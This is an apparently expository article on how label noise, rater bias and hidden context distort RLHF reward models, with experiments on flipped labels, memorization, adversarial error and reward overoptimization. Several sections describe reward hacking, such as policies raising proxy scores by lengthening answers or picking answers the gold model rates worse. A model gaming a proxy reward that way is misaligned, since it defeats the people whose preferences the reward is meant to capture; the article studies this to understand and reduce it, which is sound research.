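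With three responses, even uniform label flips can produce win rates that no single set of scores fits. If A's score is 2.20 above B's and B's is 2.20 above C's, then A is 4.39 above C and wins 98.8 percent of their comparisons. After 25 percent of labels are flipped, A beats B in 70 percent of labels, B beats C in 70 percent, and A beats C in 74.4 percent. The first two rates imply gaps of 0.85 each, which put A 1.69 above C, but the third implies a gap of only 1.07.

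If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the loss is lowest with gaps of about 0.65 between neighbors. The model then ranks the responses correctly, but it predicts 66 percent for neighboring responses, which is too low, and 79 percent for A against C, which is too high.

The model can rank responses in the wrong order if some pairs are missing from the data. Suppose A is never compared with C, and a fourth response D, slightly better than A, is compared only with C. A then scores 1.69 above C, based on their comparisons with B, while D scores about 1.07 above C, so the model ranks D below A. This error would remain even with unlimited labels. In a real reward model, shared features would connect D to other responses and could reduce the error.

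Noise does not distort the scores this way if raters err more often on close pairs, such that every gap between scores shrinks by the same proportion. The Bradley-Terry model then still fits exactly. Uniform flips shrink the gaps unevenly because they also reverse choices that no attentive rater would get wrong.

Only the order of rewards matters for best-of-n sampling, so shrunken gaps do no harm. In policy-gradient training, shrunken gaps act like a stronger KL penalty, and so do random errors in the reward itself. The penalty is in effect 2.6 times as strong for A and B, and 4.1 times as strong for A and C. Nishimori and colleagues prove that any reward model with the correct order still yields a policy better than the starting one, if training finds the best policy under the penalty. The size of the improvement depends on the gaps.

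### Experiments with flipped labels

In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy on new pairs. Guessing is right half the time, so a model with a peak accuracy of 70 percent would be barely better than chance, at 55 percent, if it kept 79 percent of its peak. If it kept 95 percent, its accuracy would be about 66 percent. The weakest result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data.

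When the flip rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, as the flipping formula implies. Calibration improved. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30 percent of labels flipped. This is probably because the models were overconfident to begin with and the noise happened to correct it. A model that had already matched the mean preference would have become underconfident.

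Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in Bai and colleagues' data, trained two smaller models (86 million and 2 billion parameters) for one pass, and measured accuracy and score gaps. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the 86-million-parameter model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and it stayed above 61 percent with 30 percent flipped. The score gaps shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16 percent in the 86-million-parameter model and 33 percent in the 2-billion-parameter model. By the flipping formula, the gaps of a model that fits exactly must halve by a flip rate of 25 percent, so the larger model stayed more confident than its labels justified.

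Accuracy also doesn't show how much the ranking changes. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, Wu's smaller model ordered 11 percent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. With 30 percent flipped, it ordered 20 percent differently, and the correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Random flips do not favor longer responses, but they weaken the evidence for subtler qualities, so a crude, easily learned feature like length can account for more of the score.

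Nishimori and colleagues report a much worse result for the logistic loss. They trained a network to compare 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8 percent with no labels flipped to 66.2 percent with 30 percent flipped. A network trained on the same flipped labels with the ramp loss, which limits how much any single label can affect training, reached 82.2 percent. The flipped labels therefore still contained most of the information, but the network trained with the logistic loss failed to learn it. Training ran for a hundred passes through the data, long enough for a network to start memorizing individual wrong labels.

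A larger and more recent experiment asks how much reward an optimizer can gain from noisy comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, first derive an upper limit. If responses vary in quality with standard deviation s, then no policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can improve average quality by more than about

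s · √( 2 · min(K, log M) )

The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows like √(log n). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

Label noise leaves this limit unchanged. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit despite the noise. Their construction compares each of m responses with all the others and ranks the responses by their share of wins. Each share averages m − 1 independent labels, so its noise shrinks as m grows.

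Their experiment gives the reward model no such repetition. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, called the gold reward, and used that model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Each response appeared in only one pair. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, used them for best-of-n sampling on new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n. In the noisy version, they sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels. Two raters that noisy would agree only 55 to 66 percent of the time, which is near or below the low end of the range reported in studies of human raters.

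With noisy labels, the achievable reward still grew with the square root of log M, though it followed that curve less closely. The curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation with clean labels and 95.1 percent with noisy ones for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 98.9 and 96.3 percent for one with 1.7 billion. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. The fit describes only the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced the reward at each size.

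The result supports the view that fitting pools labels across responses, since no response had a second label to correct the first. But the conditions were favorable, because the noise was independent from pair to pair and the better response in every pair was still more likely to win.

### Errors that lean in one direction

Averaging does not remove errors that lean in one direction, such as the crowdworkers' preference for responses with broken web addresses. These errors shift the mean preference, so a perfectly fitted reward model reproduces them.

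Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could be another source. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They present no data from preference raters. Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderation, which often uses similar contractors.

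The effect of these errors can be calculated the same way whatever their cause. If 20 percent of the labels come from strained raters, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, the mean preference for that response rises by 3 points. A preference of 50 percent becomes 53 percent, and the fitted reward gap between the two responses shifts by 0.12. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 when β is 0.1.

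Errors shared within a group of raters are harmful even when they have no overall bias. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1. Their votes are then about as informative as 48 independent ones, according to a standard formula from survey research. The standard error of a 50 percent preference rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 for illustration.

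*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* provides some evidence that rater errors can lean in one direction. It analyzes PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts.

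Part of this difference may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points, the paper's threshold, so harsh raters will tend to look consistent. Random answers on a bounded scale also pull averages toward the middle. If a prompt deserves 90 and a rater answers at random one time in five, the rater's average is 82, even if the rater is not lenient. Either way, the errors in these ratings do not average to zero. Random answers do less harm to comparisons, because they pull each preference toward 50 percent without changing which option is preferred.

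Asking raters to review their own choices would probably catch few errors. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot responses and explain some of their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object 91 percent of the time.

### Noise that depends on the responses

Raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as typical of preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. As long as fewer than half the labels on a pair are wrong, the mean preference still favors the better response. But the gaps between responses shrink by different amounts on different pairs, which can cause errors when the model adds up the value of several features.

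Suppose careful raters would prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 90 percent of the time, and a polite answer to a curt one also 90 percent of the time. Ordinary raters spot rudeness easily but find the subject difficult, so 5 percent of their politeness labels and 40 percent of their correctness labels are flipped. The flipping formula gives a preference of 86 percent and a gap of 1.82 for politeness, and 58 percent and 0.32 for correctness. If the reward model learned each gap from pairs that differ only in that feature, it would score a polite wrong answer 1.49 above a curt right one, although careful raters would consider the two equally good.

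Each wrong label in this example was a random mistake, but together they produce a fixed error that more labels would not remove. Replacing the reward model with live raters would not remove it either, because their average has the same imbalance, so a policy trained on either would learn to be polite before it learned to be correct.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares uniform and feature-dependent errors in simulated robots that learn to move from preferences between short clips. A program supplied the preferences and made errors at rates of 10 to 40 percent. The training method tried to detect and correct wrong labels. For a running robot with 30 percent errors, the final reward was 473 when the errors were uniform and 182 when they fell on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. For a walking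 robot the order reversed, with 363 for uniform errors and 498 for errors on close pairs. Results varied widely between the five runs in each setting, so the comparison is better evidence that the location of the errors matters than of which location is worst.

Another of their experiments used a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters as the rater in the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. It labelled 45.8 percent of the pairs incorrectly. Policies trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, whereas uniform errors at the same rate gave −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. The reward model could still learn from pairs whose images clearly differed.

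Wu found the opposite in a test on chatbot data. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The test is harsher than natural noise because it reversed every label in each group. Raters who can't tell two responses apart would be right about half the time, so their labels would be uninformative but not systematically wrong. This harshness doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little damage, and the result needs repeating on other data.

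### Differences between raters that the reward model cannot see

Much of what fitting treats as noise is lasting disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs that annotators disagreed on and judged that more than 75 percent of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. These are differences in taste or interpretation, and the same raters might well disagree again if they relabeled the pairs.

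A reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or anything else that affected the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They ask what a single score per response represents when hidden context affects the labels.

Their answer is a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats the other responses:

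BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

Their Theorem 3.1 states that fitting ranks responses by Borda count if the data include every pair equally often, labels are unlimited, and the model can assign any score to any response. The slope of the loss is zero at the minimum, so the total wins the model predicts for each response must equal the wins that response actually received. A response with more wins therefore needs a higher score.

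The theorem also implies that uniform flips preserve the ranking for any flip rate f below 50 percent, because they turn each win probability p into f + (1 − 2f)p and therefore each Borda count BC into f + (1 − 2f)BC. In the earlier example, D fell below A because the data compared D only with C. Real datasets also compare some pairs more often than others, since they mostly contain responses that some earlier policy tended to write, so a response's score depends partly on which responses it was compared with.

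For ordinary noise, the Borda ranking is the desired ranking by mean value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that fitting ranks responses by their mean value if each response's value to a random rater equals its mean value plus an error, and the errors are independent and identically distributed across responses. The theorem also requires that a response with even a slightly higher mean value win more than half of its comparisons against the other response. Normal and uniform errors meet this condition.

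The ranking changes when a minority cares much more than the majority. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it is worth 10 points to the 20 percent of students with low incomes and minus 1 point to the other 80 percent, who find it irritating. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points, but it loses 80 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

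The one-vote limit that reduced the television pun's advantage also reduces the Pell Grant's. It works against both responses that delight a few people for bad reasons and responses that a few people need, and no one can tell the two apart from the labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4).

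Their small simulation shows how far a ranking by Borda count can diverge from a ranking by mean value. Alternatives have mean values between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone agrees on the value. From 0.8 upward, an alternative is worth either double its mean or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The definition of the Borda count implies that the alternative with a mean of 1 wins 55 percent of its comparisons, the same as one worth 0.45, while one just below 0.8 wins nearly 90 percent. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely, so an optimizer would choose an alternative just below 0.8 and avoid all those on which people disagree.

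In Bai and colleagues' dataset, the hidden context was the criterion raters used. They chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in the other, but a reward model trained on both parts receives no information about which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7 percent of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness labels in 52.4 percent, and one trained on both in 25.1 percent. Averaging replaced the disagreement between the two criteria with a compromise under which a sufficiently helpful answer could outscore a safe one.

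## When fitting stores the noise

In the earlier example of 400 summary pairs, the reward model learned a single weight for an opening compliment. Its average loss was 0.65, barely below the 0.69 of a model that guesses. A network with billions of weights can go much lower. Each of the 144 pairs whose rater rejected the compliment contains a detail that no other pair has, such as a name or an odd turn of phrase, and the network can adjust the score for that detail until it fits the label. Memorizing individual labels this way can remove the remaining 0.65 of loss, far more than the 0.04 removed by learning the real pattern.

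When a reward model memorizes a mistaken label, a rater's one-time mistake becomes a fixed error. Suppose the rater who compared the two beach-date summaries chose A in a hurry and would choose B the next day. If raters scored the policy's output directly, the mistake would count once, but a reward model that has memorized the label overrates A every time it scores that summary.

The size of the error depends on how long training lasts. If no other label affects the gap d between the two scores, the label for A raises d at a rate of 1 − σ(d), the probability that the model still gives to the opposite choice. The gap grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. Starting from zero, it reaches 2.2 after 10 units of training, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000.

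### One unlucky comparison

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use three responses to show how a single label can mislead an optimizer. Response 1 is worth 1 point and responses 2 and 3 are worth 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model response 1 beats either of them 73 percent of the time. The dataset compares responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. Response 3 has a 27 percent chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, fitting a model that can score each response freely raises response 3's score above response 1's without limit, and a policy that maximizes the score always writes response 3.

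If response 1 wins the single comparison, the fitted gap is also infinitely too large, but the best response still ranks first, so the policy is unharmed. Optimization therefore amplifies the errors that overrate a bad response. With ten rarely compared responses instead of one, the probability that at least one wins by luck is 96 percent. New raters would soon expose the mistake, because they would prefer response 1 about three times in four.

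If every pair keeps its share of the comparisons as the dataset grows, the fitted scores converge to the true ones and the error disappears. The error can persist only if some pairs stay rare. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with three responses in which, with a probability of at least 9 percent, the model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, the rare pair receives exactly one label about 37 percent of the time, and 27 percent of those labels favor the worse response.

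Almost every pair in a real preference dataset is this rare, but the responses share features, so one label can't move one response's score as freely as in the example. In real data, a closer counterpart to response 3 is an unusual phrase, format or topic that happened to appear in a few winning responses.

### Errors close to a memorized label

A memorized label produces a brittle exploit only if a small change of wording can make the error appear or disappear. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, for which researchers measure adversarial error, the share of images for which some alteration below a set size produces a wrong answer.

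Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, compared adversarial error with ordinary test error in networks trained on wrong labels. In their simplest experiment, every image was a copy of one handwritten 0 or one handwritten 1 with random noise added to its pixels, and they flipped a fraction of the 4,000 training labels. When the pixel noise was slight, the network could not tell the copies apart, so it failed to memorize the wrong labels and both kinds of error stayed low. When the pixel noise was strong, the network used it to recognize individual images and fitted every label. Its test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates, but its adversarial error jumped.

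The same thing happened on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels and test error rose much more slowly. In the simpler experiment, Sanyal and colleagues also found that most of the altered images that caused errors lay close to mislabeled training images in the network's internal representation. An attacker could therefore cause an error by moving an image toward one that the network had memorized with the wrong label.

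Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that any classifier has this weakness if it fits enough noisy data perfectly. They assume that each input has one correct label and that random flips corrupt a fraction η of the training labels. Take a bounded region that contains a share μ of all inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. Suppose the number of training examples m satisfies

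m ≥ (8N / (μη)) · log(2N/δ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial error is at least μ/4 against an attacker who can move an input by a distance ρ. If the region contains all inputs, this lower bound is 25 percent.

To see why, suppose inputs fall evenly into 1,000 clusters, each narrower than ρ and with a single correct label, and a quarter of the training labels are wrong. With 40,000 training examples, each cluster gets ten wrong labels on average, and the chance that a given cluster gets none is about 1 in 22,000. Almost every input then lies within ρ of a mislabeled training example that the classifier has fitted. The classifier can still have nearly perfect test accuracy, because it may be wrong only at the mislabeled examples. The theorem requires about 340,000 examples when N is 1,000 and δ is 5 percent, because it also covers inputs that are spread less evenly.

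The required sample size, N, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so most real datasets are far too small. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, would need about 10^784 examples, yet the effect is already strong with 50,000. They also show that no smaller sample would be enough for every classifier. On a high-dimensional sphere, some classifiers can stay robust while fitting a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with the dimension, because they confine each error to a tiny area around its example. In real networks, the errors evidently spread further. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that this happens because of the kinds of boundary that networks tend to learn.

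The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a reward model trained on 100,000 varied comparisons. It could apply to a part of the data where many inputs are nearly identical. If a tenth of all comparisons were near copies of one another and a quarter of the labels were wrong, about 1,200 labels would be enough to guarantee an adversarial error of 2.5 percent. But Sanyal and colleagues' network failed to tell near copies apart, so a reward model might never fit all of those labels.

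The type of label noise also affects how much robustness a network loses by fitting it. Uniform random flips are almost as harmful as flips chosen by an adversary, if the training set is somewhat larger and the attacker can move inputs twice as far. Human mistakes do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on two collections of everyday photographs that people had relabeled, with three annotators per image and a majority vote. About 9 percent of the labels were wrong in one collection and 40 percent in the other. Networks that fitted these labels were more robust than networks that fitted random errors at the same rate, and in the collection with 9 percent errors, the network was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

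A likely reason is that people mostly mislabeled unusual images, which have few others near them. Preference data may be worse in this respect, because most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't use a majority vote to remove many of the careless mistakes.

### Fitting noisy numbers

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves a similar result for linear regression, which, like a reward model, outputs a number instead of a class. The result covers models with more features than training examples that fit every label exactly with the smallest possible weights. Under certain conditions on how the data vary across features, such a model's average prediction error falls to zero as the dataset grows, even though it has fitted all the noise. But its adversarial error grows without limit unless the noise is very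 small. A model that fits noise-free labels in the same way stays robust, so the fitted noise causes the weakness.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that each of 1,000 training responses has a private feature of size 0.1 that occurs nowhere else, and that every label is off by 1 point. The model can fit each label error by giving the private feature a weight of 10 or −10. New responses lack these features, so their scores are unaffected. An attacker can gain 1 point by adding 0.1 of one private feature, or about 32 points by spreading a change of the same total length across all 1,000. This larger gain grows with the square root of the number of memorized labels.

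Hao and Zhang show that, under further conditions, penalizing large weights (ridge regression) cannot make both kinds of error small, whatever the strength of the penalty. They extend the main result to a simplified model of two-layer neural networks. However, their attacker can change thousands of features by tiny amounts, while a policy can only choose different words, so it may be unable to produce the combination of features that would raise the score most.

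### Whether reward models memorize their labels

These results concern models that fit all or nearly all of their training labels, but developers usually stop training a reward model well before that. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs for one pass through the data because further training raised its loss on new comparisons. When they shuffled all the pairs together, even one pass caused overfitting, because labelers had ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and each response therefore appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in a single step.

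Research papers often train for more than one pass over the data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both used two passes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* allowed up to 600, but it trained only a small network on top of a frozen language model and stopped after 30 passes without improvement.

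Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about memorization. They flipped 40 percent of the labels in a dataset, trained a reward model in the ordinary way, and examined the 40 percent of pairs that it fitted worst. Flipped pairs made up 78 percent of this group, compared with the roughly 40 percent expected if the model had memorized every label. The model therefore fitted most of the flipped labels poorly. It did not necessarily memorize the other flipped labels either, since some flips will have corrected labels that were originally wrong.

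When some labels are wrong, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the loss on correct labels and the loss on wrong ones. Minimizing this sum recovers the mean preference, as in the earlier example of summaries A and B. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that, because the loss has this form, ordinary training inherently forces a model to memorize noise, but memorization also requires a flexible model, few labels and long training.

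### Early stopping and soft labels

Networks tend to learn shared patterns before they memorize exceptions. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with copies of two digits, the network had learned to separate the digits by step 20 without fitting the wrong labels, and few adversarial changes to the input could fool it. By step 160 it had fitted every wrong label, and many more changes could fool it. Stopping training early therefore reduced both memorization and adversarial error.

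The 400 summary pairs suggest why this is the usual order. At the start of training, each label has an equally strong effect on the weights it changes. 256 labels favor the compliment and 144 go against it, so their net effect on the compliment's weight is that of 112 labels, while the weight of a detail that occurs in only one pair gets the effect of one label.

The disadvantage is that the network cannot distinguish a rare but correct label from a wrong one. Sanyal and colleagues encountered this with adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images to make it robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the strongest version lowered test accuracy from 95.3 to 81.6 percent, and they attribute part of the drop to unusual images that the network no longer learned. A reward model that doesn't fit isolated labels would likewise lose the label from the one rater who checked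 a fact that the others missed.

Adversarial training didn't prevent memorization entirely, either. In a test on MNIST with 15 percent random labels, an ordinary network fitted all the training labels. The adversarially trained network failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. But 15 percent of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000, so it must still have fitted most of the random labels.

Soft labels limit memorization by changing the target. If a developer records each choice as a 90 percent preference instead of a certainty, a single label can push the gap no higher than 2.20. A wrong label still pushes the gap in the wrong direction, but the model stores a smaller error. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model of this type and found that, with no added flips, its average accuracy over five tests matched the ordinary model's. It was 2.1 points more accurate with 20 percent of the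 labels flipped and 0.9 points less accurate with 40 percent flipped.

Zhu and colleagues' method, iterative data smoothing, moves every label part of the way toward the model's current prediction after each training pass. For the pair with 1,000 comparisons, the prediction soon matches the observed share of wins, so moving the labels toward it leaves their average unchanged. For the pair with one comparison, the prediction is still close to 50 percent when the label starts moving toward it. If labels move a tenth of the way each time, the lone label's total effect on training can never exceed that of ten passes at its initial strength. Zhu and colleagues report that the method improved reward models in simulations with a few responses and in experiments with neural networks.

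The method works only if the model's predictions are more accurate than the labels they replace. Otherwise, the model reinforces its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues observed this with a related technique, in which a reward model discards the pairs it fits worst. With 40 percent of labels flipped, that model scored 67.6 percent on a separate benchmark, compared with 71.5 percent for one that kept every pair. When two reward models chose pairs for each other, the better one reached 74.4 percent.

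### Policies trained on noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect on the policy. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on the original labels and another after randomly flipping 30 percent of them, then used PPO to train a policy against each. A separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The gold reward rose steadily for the policy trained without added flips but fell late in training for the other policy, which also moved further from its starting point in KL divergence. On a test of helpfulness, the policy trained without added flips had a win rate of 74.3 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for the other.

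This is a large loss, and we would expect a late fall in the gold reward if the policy had learned to exploit stored errors. But flipped labels also weaken the true signal, which by itself makes the policy worse. In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, doubling the standard deviation of the error lowers the winner's quality from about 2.3 to about 1.4 without any brittle exploit.

Weaker scores alone would not make the gold reward fall in that example, but cruder scores could. Wu's random flips, for instance, tied scores more closely to length. A policy that responded by lengthening all its answers would be using a broad exploit, not a memorized label. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, similarly attribute reward models' poor generalization to noisy annotations combined with networks' tendency to rely on superficial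 cues such as length and phrasing.

The larger KL divergence also suggests that the noise did more than weaken the reward signal. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores, so if that were their only effect, the policy should have moved less from its starting point, but it moved more. However, many versions of PPO rescale the rewards, which would cancel the shrinkage, and a policy that had learned to exploit length would also have moved far.

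The policy could have exploited any label errors the reward model had memorized, because Zhang and colleagues took the prompts for policy training from the same dataset as the comparisons. But an error tied to one prompt raises the score only on that prompt. A large loss on a general test of helpfulness is therefore better explained by a change in the policy's overall behavior than by a collection of such errors.

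Dai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the data for a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, then added 15 percent label noise. They compared several training algorithms, and each reached a lower gold reward with the noise than without it, although they present the results only as curves. Most of the algorithms overoptimized even without added noise, so the noise can't be the only cause of the falling gold reward.

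Their algorithm penalizes the policy for choosing words that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training responses. This keeps the policy's word choices close to the training data, where any memorized labels would be. The algorithm still avoided overoptimization in the run with 15 percent noise. This suggests memorized labels were not the main cause of overoptimization in these experiments, though the penalty applies to individual words and does not keep whole responses close to those in the data.

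*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* trained policies with GRPO against reward models fitted to noisy safety labels. It compared ordinary fitting with a method that excludes labels that conflict with those of similar responses. For a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. The comparison did not include a policy trained on clean labels, so it doesn't measure how much harm the noise did.

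### How much noise the datasets contain

The relevance of these experiments depends on how much noise real datasets contain. The same paper estimated this with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
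| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues' data) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures probably overstate the number of mistakes. If 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF were random errors, crowdworkers would agree with even a perfect judge only 61 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues measured about 63 percent agreement with researchers, who surely made some mistakes too. The paper also counts 321,600 samples in this dataset, twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that it assessed each response separately. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabeled.

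Some labels that look like noise also reflect a different criterion. In one of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues' reward model fitted worst, the prompt is a request for a good place to hide evidence, and the label favors the response that gives advice over the one that refuses. A rater judging only helpfulness could have chosen the advice deliberately and would choose it again.

Noise in the original labels also affects the comparison between the two policies. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 to 30 percent of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy. If 25 percent of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30 percent of them at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 40 percent. The experiment would then have compared two noisy datasets, and the policy with the 74.3 percent win rate would have come from a reward model trained on the one with 25 percent wrong labels.

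A different experiment could separate stored noise from a weakened signal. A developer would train two reward models on the same pairs, flipping 30 percent of the labels independently for each, and then optimize a policy against one of them. Both models would have an equally weak signal and a similar reliance on length, but would have memorized different flipped labels. If most of the policy's gain in score disappeared when the second model scored it, stored flips would be the likely cause. Comparing two models trained on identical flips would show how much of the difference came from randomness in training.

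## Errors that remain when every label is correct

A reward model cannot learn rating mistakes from labels that contain none. Gao and colleagues produced such labels by replacing human raters with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses and always preferred the response to which it gave the higher reward. Labelling a pair again would have given the same answer, so the data contained no label noise.

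Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and PPO. The proxies' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling returned "A sponge", which the proxy scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, which shows that the gold model is itself an imperfect judge. Results on a single question are erratic, and the clear rise and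 fall in gold reward appears only in averages over many questions.

The labels recorded which response was better but not by how much. This missing information can't explain the fall under best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Two simple formulas fit the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward:

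Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

PPO: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly it bends downward. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the gain and the distance at which it peaks. The gain disappears at twice the peak's distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at n = 1,000, the whole gain would be lost only at roughly n = 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

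Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In the PPO experiments, one value of α fitted every proxy size, and β fell as the proxies grew. The size of the policy mattered much less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was nearly the same. Only two policy sizes were tested, but the result suggests that overoptimization depends mainly on the reward model.

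Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether these proxies needed more training steps by training some for four passes through 2,000 comparisons. The extra passes did not change the gold reward after optimization, but one pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which took the same number of steps, raised it substantially. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on new pairs. The proxies' loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

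This check also shows that repeated labels would add nothing when the labels are already correct. A gold model that labelled each pair four times would produce four identical copies of the dataset, and training on them would be nearly the same as training for four passes. However, the check used datasets close to the size at which the proxies began to learn, so extra passes might have a different effect on larger datasets.

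In the PPO experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

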